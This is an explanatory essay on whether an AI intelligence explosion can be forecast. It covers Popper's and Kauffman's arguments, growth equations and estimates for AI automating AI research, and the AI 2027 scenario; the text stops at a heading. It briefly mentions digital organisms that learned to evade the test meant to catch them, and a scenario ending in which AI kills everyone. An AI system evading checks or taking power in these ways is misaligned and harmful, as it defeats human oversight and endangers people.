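Takacs traces Popper's reasoning to the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown that formal systems of mathematics cannot prove everything that is true in them. By 1957 Popper was no longer satisfied with his paper, and in 1982 he published a longer treatment in *The Open Universe*.

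Suppose a computer needs ten days to solve a problem. It cannot predict its own answer, because if it could produce the answer sooner, it would not need ten days. A computer twice as fast could find the answer on day 5 and so predict what the slower one will print on day 10. But the pair would then have the answer on day 5, and neither computer could have predicted that on day 1. This is why Popper applied his claim to whole societies of predictors as well as to single ones.

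A prediction can also change the event it predicts. If a screen forecasts whether a lamp will be on in one minute, and the lamp is wired to do the opposite, no forecast on the screen can come true. A person in the next room who knows the wiring can still predict the lamp perfectly if they keep the prediction to themselves. Rummens and Cuypers argue similarly that nothing inside a universe could predict everything in it, even if every event had a cause, because the predictions are themselves events in that universe.

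Social forecasts often risk failing because people believe them and act on them. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where capitalism was weak and change their practices to prevent a revolution. Chan and colleagues published their warning about an intelligence explosion partly to persuade governments to control its pace. If governments do so, the forecast may fail.

Yampolskiy's proof concerns people predicting something more intelligent than themselves, whereas Popper's claim would hold even for a superintelligence predicting itself. An AI system that designed its successor could not know in advance everything the successor would find out.

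John Maynard Smith, one of the founders of the theory of major transitions, reviewed Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books. He accepted that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty, but he thought Popper was too ready to call problems insoluble. Popper had suggested that the origin of life might be beyond scientific understanding for ever, and Maynard Smith hoped to live to see it explained. Popper's suggestion also fits badly with his own argument, because if we cannot predict what science will discover, we are poorly placed to guess what it will never explain.

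The technical claim establishes little because it only rules out prediction "with certainty". Nobody can foresee all the future results of science, but people may still be able to foresee something about them. To conclude that history is unpredictable, Popper needs the stronger claim that nobody can foresee anything about those results.

Popper said his argument rules out predictions of historical events only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. It allows predictions that something will happen under stated conditions, which economists use to test their theories. The forecast that AI progress would speed up tenfold once AI research is fully automated has this form. However, people would first have to discover how to automate all of that research, so Popper's argument applies to any forecast of when that will happen.

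### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made Popper's point with a story in his 1981 book *After Virtue*. A man in the Stone Age predicts to a companion that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

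MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because a full prediction would have to contain the concept. He thinks some things in social life can still be predicted, for example from timetables and from statistical patterns such as the rise in colds every winter.

The wheel story is persuasive because anyone who can describe a wheel has nearly invented it. Other inventions are easy to describe by what they do but very hard to make. People could describe a flying machine long before anyone built one, and Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in 1965 without knowing how to design it. A forecaster can therefore predict when a machine will do all AI research as well as the best human team, and everyone will understand the forecast. MacIntyre's argument shows only that the forecaster cannot also provide the design.

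Sometimes scientists can even predict the content of a discovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier explained why the orbit of Uranus did not match Newton's theory. Each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the difference, and an observatory in Berlin then found Neptune there. Popper could reply that Adams and Le Verrier had made the discovery themselves and that the observatory only confirmed it.

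Le Verrier later tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory implied. He predicted a planet closer to the Sun, but no such planet exists. Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier's method worked when the answer followed from existing theory, but he could not tell in advance whether a problem would require a theory that nobody had yet thought of.

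AI forecasters have a similar problem. They can reason from existing knowledge if present methods need only more computing power to automate research. But if automating research requires an idea as new as Einstein's, they may not even know that anything is missing.

### Laws, trends and the single history of life

Popper also objected to the way historicists use past trends. A law of nature holds whenever its conditions are met. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes the example of a thread that can carry only one pound and will break if someone hangs two pounds on it. We can't predict from this law alone that any thread will break, because someone has to hang the weight.

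Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because they know the laws and know that the conditions will stay the same. The solar system repeats its movements, and enormous distances isolate it from other stars. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so Popper thought that our ability to predict eclipses was no reason to expect that we could predict revolutions.

A trend only describes what has happened so far, and it continues only while the conditions behind it last. Marx described a trend towards the accumulation of machinery and other means of production. Popper replied that nobody should expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. The doomsday formula of 1960 failed in much this way, when growing wealth no longer led to more children. Popper wrote that the historicist suffers from a poverty of imagination because he cannot imagine his favourite trend ending.

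However, some trends in technology have lasted long enough to be useful for prediction. In 1972, the best chips had 3,500 transistors, and nobody could have explained how engineers would make the chips of 2022. But anyone who expected the number of transistors to double every two years would have predicted about 117 billion for 2022, close to the actual figure of 114 billion. Making those chips required a long series of inventions, so this would have been a successful prediction about the growth of knowledge, even though it would not have identified the inventions.

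The difficulty was knowing which rate to use. In 1965 Gordon Moore, after whom the trend is named, expected the number to double every year for the next decade. A forecaster who applied that rate from 1972 would have predicted about four billion billion transistors for 2022. The two-year doubling also lasted only because the industry kept increasing its research effort. A careful forecaster in 1972 would have had to ask whether companies would keep paying for that increase, the kind of question Popper wanted people to ask.

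Even an accurate trend may leave out most of what people want to know. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, cites an estimate that the world's computing capacity per person grew by 58% a year between 1986 and 2007, or about 15,000-fold. Someone who had predicted this growth in 1986 would have known that computing would become extremely cheap, but could not have predicted search engines or social networks from the trend.

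Popper's objection to laws of evolution is more radical. Living things obey the laws of physics, chemistry and heredity, but the evolution of life on Earth is a single historical process. Scientists have to test a proposed law on new cases, but they have no second history of life to test it on. Watching a single process also doesn't reveal how it will continue. Someone who had seen only one caterpillar, however carefully they watched it, could not predict that it would turn into a butterfly. Biologists can predict this because they have watched many caterpillars do so.

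If Popper is right, Turchin's account of metasystem transitions and Korotayev's curve of turning points describe the past but are not laws that can be used to make forecasts. However, some steps in the history of life happened several times, so it is less of a single case than Popper suggests. Turney notes that animals, plants and fungi evolved multicellular bodies independently. Biologists can compare these cases for common features. Kremer similarly compared five regions that rising seas had separated.

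The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Hudelson's 1980 objection that Popper had not shown that laws of social development are impossible. This is a fair criticism, since a law can be true even if people have had only one chance to observe it, though they would have little reason to trust it. There is even less basis for a law about intelligence explosions than for one about the evolution of bodies, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. Hanson counted farming and industry as earlier cases of the same kind, but Yudkowsky objected that they are not similar enough.

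### Kauffman's unlistable functions

Kauffman thinks the difficulty goes deeper than a shortage of cases. One of his favourite examples is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that keeps a fish from sinking or rising. On his account, it evolved from the lungs of early fish. Water got into some of these lungs, and a sac containing both air and water was useful for controlling depth. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live in them, so the organ also created opportunities for other species.

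Kauffman claims that nobody could have listed these functions in advance, even with complete knowledge of the early fish. He makes the same point with a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. A screwdriver has no definite number of uses, and no procedure would list them all, because each use depends on what else is in the world. A lung, too, has countless effects besides supplying oxygen, and any of them might become useful in some future environment.

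Kauffman concludes that people cannot even give probabilities for what evolution will do. Someone about to toss a coin a thousand times does not know the result, but does know all the possible results and can calculate how likely each one is. He argues that nobody knows the set of possible results for the future of life, so nobody can calculate their probabilities.

This argument is convincing if the goal is a full list of future functions. But a forecaster can ask a narrower question with only two possible answers, such as whether the world economy will double within a single year before 2050. "Yes" and "no" cover every possibility, including those that involve technologies nobody has thought of.

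Such probabilities can also be tested if there are enough of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if events that she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Suppose she picks fifty inventions that people are trying to make and, without knowing how any of them will work, gives each a 10% chance of arriving within five years. If five or so arrive, her estimates were about right, but if twenty arrive, they were far too low.

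But calibration does not help with questions that nobody thinks to ask. In 1900 someone could have estimated the chance of a major war within twenty years, but not the chance of a computer virus, because there were no computers. A good record on five-year questions about known inventions would also be weak evidence of skill on a forty-year question about an unprecedented event.

Kauffman applied his argument to AI in a 2022 paper with Andrea Roli and Johannes Jaeger. They argued that algorithms cannot find and exploit new uses for things as organisms do, so present approaches cannot lead to truly general AI. If true, this would count against an explosion of the kind Good described. But Ofria's self-copying programs, which were simple algorithms, found a new use for the test meant to catch them, as a signal to pause their copying. Ofria had not foreseen this, which does support Kauffman's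 claim that people cannot list new functions in advance.

### Conditions for a transition

Even if nobody can list what evolution will produce, there may be general conditions under which it keeps producing new things, and Turney proposed a set of them in 2018. Biologists usually say that natural selection requires variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. Turney thinks these conditions are enough for limited evolution, such as a species adapting to a colder climate, but not for evolution that keeps producing new kinds of things. The usual conditions take the levels of organisation as given, so they do not explain how single cells became parts of an animal.

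His five conditions apply to anything that is both a whole and a part of something larger, such as a cell, a company or a component of a machine:

- Reproduction: new units copy one parent or blend several.
- Fission and fusion: units can split into their parts or combine into larger units.
- Differential fitness: inherited differences affect how many offspring a unit has.
- Cooperation: new mechanisms keep appearing that make parts give up some of their own success for the sake of the whole.
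- Heritable variation: offspring can inherit changes, including changes in how units reproduce, combine and cooperate.

Turney checked his conditions against the features of 15 past transitions. Seven are biological, from the first enclosed groups of molecules to insect colonies. Seven are cultural, including the domestication of plants, the plough, iron, fossil fuels and information technology. The fifteenth, language, links the two groups. In the origin of mitochondria, for example, the merger counted as fusion, and the later move of some genes into the host's genome enforced cooperation.

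Turney found that the conditions could account for all 15 cases. This is a weak test, because he already knew that every case was a transition. He included no cases in which the conditions held and no transition followed, so the test could not show whether the conditions distinguish transitions from other events. The conditions are also very flexible. Turney counts both farming, as a union of people and plants, and the growth of societies as fusion. Fission plays little part in any of the 15 transitions, so they provide hardly any evidence that it is necessary.

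A better test would start from the conditions and predict the outcome. Turney suggests building a simulation that meets all five conditions, starting it from a simplified version of the world before a known transition, and seeing whether the transition happens. He knew of no existing simulation that met all five.

Even a successful test would not give a date for a transition, because Turney looked for conditions that make one possible and deliberately left aside what makes one likely. Living things have presumably met his conditions for billions of years, but the transitions on his list are few and far apart. The conditions could help someone judge whether AI systems are able to evolve into something new, but not how long that would take.

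### Whether, when, how fast and what follows

None of these arguments rules out predicting whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Someone can predict that AI will one day do all the work of improving AI without knowing how. Popper's argument is still a reason for modesty, because the missing discoveries may be much harder than they look, or impossible. Turney's conditions could at most show that a transition of some kind is possible.

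Forecasts of dates are more vulnerable to these arguments. A forecaster can reasonably date something that depends on many small improvements, as with transistors, because a delay in one matters little if others arrive early. A date that depends on a single unknown idea is little better than a guess. Vinge's forecast combined the two, since he had a trend for hardware but nothing comparable for software. Popper's distinction between laws and trends applies even to the hardware part, because that trend could have ended if companies had stopped paying for it.

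MacIntyre and Kauffman are most convincing about what follows an intelligence explosion. If AI systems made a century's worth of discoveries in a few years, nobody today could list those discoveries or all the uses that people and machines would find for them. Broader predictions are still possible, for instance that cheap automated labour would lower wages in some jobs, but they leave out much of what a government would need to know to prepare.

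These arguments affect forecasts of speed least, as long as the forecasts are conditional. Popper allows predictions of the form "if this happens, then that will follow", and a forecast of an explosion's speed can take this form. If AI does all the research and each doubling of research effort improves the software by a known amount, a forecaster can calculate the rate of progress. Fermi's team could work out how fast their reactor would run because they had measured what neutrons do in uranium. A forecaster of take-off would need similar measurements of how research effort affects AI, and some reason to think that they will still hold once machines do the research.

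## Growth equations for AI that improves AI

Economists and AI researchers have tried to measure how research effort affects AI. They write an equation for this relationship, estimate its constants from past progress, and work out what would happen if AI did the research.

### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, published an early version in 1985. Ord presents it as a toy model. Computers have been doubling in speed at a steady rate, say every two years, with people designing them. If AI programs running on those computers take over the design work, they think twice as fast each time the computers double in speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, as in Chalmers's example, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

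The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed does not have to double each time. If the second, third and fourth generations of machines are 4, 9 and 16 times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 3.3 years. But if they are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, the total time grows without limit and speed never becomes infinite.

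Solomonoff's model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which Thorstad's figures for real chips contradict. It also leaves out the time it takes to manufacture chips. Later models therefore let the work get harder, and most of them focus on software, which a company can change without building a factory.

### The standard equation

The current models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. Efficiency has improved quickly. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 700-fold by 2026, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The equation for its growth is:

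d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^λ*A*^(1−β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.41 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once software has doubled in efficiency, the same researchers improve it at only 71% of the previous percentage rate.

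While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it, *L* depends on how many AI researchers the company's computers can run. With a fixed amount of computing power, *C*, that number is proportional to the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into the equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^λ*A*^(1+λ−β)

Each time efficiency doubles, the company has twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. But new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate keeps rising, and efficiency follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is less than β, the growth rate keeps falling. Solomonoff's model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

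Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion in efficiency, or in labour, rather than in intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Two different parameters called r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) explain the same condition with a simple example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same computers can run two systems. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last (3, then 4.5, and so on), the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months. If each doubling instead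 takes three times as many papers as the last (6, then 18, and so on), the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. In the borderline case, each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

Eth and Davidson summarise this with the returns parameter *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the standard equation, *r* is λ/β. If research labour grows at a constant percentage rate, software can also grow at a constant rate only if the extra labour exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. This requires λ times the growth rate of labour to equal β times the growth rate of software, so software grows λ/β times as fast as labour. An explosion requires *r* to be above 1, which means λ must be greater than β.

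Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is easy to confuse with Forethought's *r* because both have to be above 1 for an explosion. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, Forethought's *r* is 2 and Ord's is 1.3. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, Forethought's is still 2, but Ord's is 1.1 and the explosion is much slower. From here on, *r* means Forethought's ratio.

### Estimates of r

The ratio is useful because people can estimate it before AI does any research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that each year AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient and the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4 times as large. The logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so *r* is 1.07. The table compares this with other estimates.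 The first image-recognition estimate comes from Eth and Davidson's report, and the others from Tadepalli's survey of the literature.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Image recognition, first estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Image recognition, third estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| AI software, mainly the cost of running it | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
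| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Five of the six central estimates are above 1, but five of the six ranges also include values below 1. The estimates are not independent, since three of them concern image recognition. Researchers often measure effort by counting people, for instance those who publish papers in the field, which ignores changes in how good those people are.

Most of these estimates cover only the efficiency of training, so Eth and Davidson raise *r* to allow for improvements after training and for entirely new abilities, each of which might double it. That gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and might have found fewer improvements without it. Each adjustment is an educated guess, and each is large enough to move *r* from one side of 1 to the other. Eth and Davidson put the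 chance of a software explosion at 30–60%, assuming AI has automated all the research, computing power stays fixed and people don't prevent it.

Whatever *r* is now, it must eventually fall, because there is some limit to what a fixed set of computers can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit is close. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years, whereas companies were already training their largest models with nearly 10^26. If software could learn as efficiently as a brain, it would need about a hundredth of that computation, so its efficiency could double six or seven times before it even matched the brain's.

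Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years' worth. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expresses little faith in the specific numbers.

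### How far a small difference moves the date

The date of the asymptote depends on λ − β. In the standard equation, each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. If λ is greater than β, these times add up to a finite total:

time to infinity = first doubling time / (1 − 2^−(λ−β))

The table applies this to a first doubling that takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

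| λ − β | Second doubling | Ten doublings | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| 0.1 | 5.6 months | 45 months | 90 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 60 months | never |
| −0.1 | 6.4 months | 84 months | never |

Lowering λ − β from 0.5 to 0.1 delays the asymptote by almost six years, and lowering it to −0.1 removes it. The second doubling takes 5.6 months when λ − β is 0.1 and 6.4 months when it is −0.1, so someone measuring that doubling would have to detect a difference of less than a month to know whether growth had an asymptote. Published estimates of how long software takes to double differ by far more than that.

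The last two columns also show that software can improve a great deal in practice without an asymptote. When λ − β is −0.1, there is no explosion, but software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in seven years. Eth and Davidson give a similar example, in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Progress slows from the start, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year, perhaps as fast as leading AI systems improve now. If *r* were 3, the doublings would take 30 days, 19 days, 12 days and so on, reaching the asymptote after about 81 days.

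Those figures assume that researchers duplicate no effort, so λ is 1. Past growth rates mostly reveal the ratio λ/β, but the date of the asymptote depends on the difference λ − β. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the asymptote comes after 55 months when λ is 1 and after 176 months when λ is 0.3. A forecaster who knew *r* exactly would still need a separate estimate of how much AI researchers duplicate each other's work, and a million copies of one model may duplicate more or less than people do.

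The uncertainty about *r* is even larger. The widest range in the table of estimates is 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.6, the low end gives a fizzle in which each doubling takes 87% longer than the last, and the high end gives a vertical asymptote after 23 months.

### Why the loop's duration matters

The standard equation treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped with the next. In practice, a company has to finish training a model before that model can help build its successor. Ord calls the time each full cycle takes the "generation time", and he proves that it determines whether a true singularity is possible.

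His theorem has two conditions. Generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the gains from those generations must add up without limit. The first condition is necessary because a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity.

For example, suppose that a system starts with a capability of 10 and squares it every three months. It reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and after a year it stands at 10 million billion. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite at every date. Now suppose instead that each generation adds only 1 to capability, but that the first takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many generations then fit into six months, so capability becomes infinite by the end of them. If generation times shrink too slowly, capability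 stays finite at every date, as with Moravec's machines that were only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast.

In continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote requires an unusual equation, such as one in which *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*. Once Ord includes generation time, such growth becomes the normal case. It happens whenever the gains grow more than in proportion to capability but the generations cannot get arbitrarily short. A rising growth rate therefore does not prove that growth is hyperbolic. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the rate kept rising this way, it would grow about 310-fold in a year without approaching an asymptote.

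Eth and Davidson had considered this obstacle and thought training runs could get shorter. If the first run takes two months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months. But the company would have to use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving its models. Davidson separately estimated that retraining would make the period between full automation and superhuman AI up to three times as long.

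Ord finds it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but such redesigns alone soon stop helping. A better training process takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The effect of a minimum generation time depends greatly on its length. In Eth and Davidson's example, if no training run can take less than a month, the runs stop getting shorter after about ten months. If the minimum is one day, they keep getting shorter for almost the full 20 months, and by then the company has trained about 39 generations of AI.

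Ord derives a plausible course for an explosion from this. Progress starts out exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth accelerates, and the hyperbola would describe only this stage. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster pace set by machines, and then levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

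His result also means that nobody can confirm or rule out an asymptote from returns measured over a few years, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course. An *r* above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but Ord also wants to know how *r* is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests requiring companies to report them. Governments would have reason to worry even without an asymptote, since Ord expects a constant tenfold speed-up to bring many of the same dangers.

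### Computing power as a bottleneck

The standard equation also leaves out experiments. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would not have a million times as many computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power in research.

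Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, research effort can keep growing as long as either input does. If σ is below 1, the scarce input sets a limit. For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and a company has one unit each of labour and computing power, weighted equally. A thousand times as much labour would not quite double its research effort, and even an infinite amount would only double it.

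If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the familiar λ > β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest they can substitute one for the other. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

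But experiments on leading models also became larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, replacing a company's total computing power with the number of experiments it could run at the scale of its largest models. Computation had become cheaper, but the price of an experiment at that scale had risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

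The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and they are poor. They consist of only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The staff figures include people who do no research. For computing power, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

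Eth and Davidson offer several reasons a shortage of computing power might not stop an explosion. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers could plan experiments more carefully, find mistakes before running them and stop a test as soon as the result was clear. They could also learn from smaller tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

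The first reason fails if useful experiments have to be as large as the best current models, because companies tend to use better software to build more capable models, not cheaper ones. Small tests help more, but Whitfill and Wu's model already allows for them. A fixed ability to learn from small tests raises the number of useful experiments only once. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small tests. Nobody yet has good evidence on whether they could.

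### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli also objects to the standard equation's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

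In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress. Under his central assumption about how far one task can make up for another, a company whose AI could do half of the tasks would get at most six times the research effort of its human staff, even with unlimited computing power. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks, so each gets less.

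Efficiency is fairly easy to define, but nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks from which to calculate capability. Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer, and uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research falls below that limit. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still did half the work, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

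Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both versions must be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, as in the table above. He ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence, and both versions of *r* were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to estimate that probability.

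Tadepalli is more confident in his finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. It was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and he calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. At his central estimate, cutting the returns to efficiency by about 6% would prevent one.

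The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. That is the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu studied, and it could make an explosion less likely. The model also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, which might make an explosion more likely. In the model, people always keep some share of the work, so it does not describe what would happen after full automation.

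### Whether the present loop sustains itself

Cunningham and eight other economists, including Whitfill and Wu, ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since companies introduced coding agents. The feedback loop is therefore too weak to sustain itself, though they find that it has been getting stronger.

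Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, estimated in 2026 on the economist Noah Smith's blog that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly and to become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check every answer. At some point, he expects, AI will also improve itself without human help. Even then, he thinks diminishing returns would prevent runaway improvement unless somebody makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

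Naam points to a gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real research. On research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person less than 15 minutes, AI agents succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They could achieve an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, whereas benchmark results suggested that they could do so on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. Naam also notes that Anthropic reported no research tasks that its AI had completed with full autonomy, although by August 2026 the AI was completing about a quarter of research tasks with only broad supervision. He acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from those in the benchmarks, but doubts that this explains such a large gap.

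Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller shortfall than Naam's, since 15% is only about 1.7 times 9%. Both estimates imply that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, though they may not measure exactly the same thing.

A large shortfall today could also close quickly, because the feedback stays weak until AI does much of the work, as in Bostrom's account of the crossover. Doubling AI's efficiency adds 10% to research labour if AI supplies 10% of it, and 100% if AI supplies all of it. Automation could therefore make the feedback ten times as strong without any change in how hard ideas are to find. In the standard equation, with human labour and computing power fixed, progress starts to accelerate once AI's share of the labour exceeds 1/*r*. This threshold is 53% if *r* is 1.89 and 93% if *r* is 1.07, and it cannot be reached if *r* is below 1.

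Naam's evidence about how often people have to help is therefore a good reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but a weaker reason to doubt that one would follow full automation. The second doubt depends on *r* being below 1 once AI does all the work, and the published estimates are too uncertain to show that it is. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too. Smith is agnostic about the argument and thinks it may matter less than people assume, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not there is an explosion.

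In a note for METR (July 2026), Cunningham and Whitfill described the calibration in an earlier version of their paper as very loose. They listed many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing figures they can already measure. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide their research budgets between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

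## AI 2027, its revisions and the measured acceleration

On 5 November 2026 METR partly answered Cunningham and colleagues' questions about progress inside AI companies, but only for Anthropic. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI research to 2027. The group's best-known scenario had placed an intelligence explosion in that year, but for much of the time since publishing it, the group's members had expected one later.

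### The take-off of 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it builds AI systems that speed up AI research. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. The take-off has four milestones:

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of research compared with people alone |
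|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

A superhuman coder does the work of the company's best engineers faster and more cheaply, and a superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research. The third system is far better than any person at AI research, and the last is far better at every kind of thinking. At 25 times the human pace, software progress that would take people alone about two years takes one month.

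In the scenario, a shortage of computing power limits how much AI speeds up research. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model that thinks about 50 times as fast as people, but research speeds up only about 50-fold because the copies have to wait for experiments.

Many readers took the title as a prediction. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that Kokotajlo's team had called 2027 the most likely year for fully autonomous programming, and that some members expected it later. The most likely year can come well before the median. For example, 2027 could have a 20% chance and every other year at most 15%, with most of the probability still falling after 2027 because the possible dates stretch far into the future.

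The psychologist Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario as fiction. Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risks, objected that AI would need many more practical skills to cope with the real world, and that the world's inertia would delay any complete change in society. Murray's objection applies more to the effects of a take-off than to its start, because the scenario begins inside a company whose main product is software.

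### Later, then earlier

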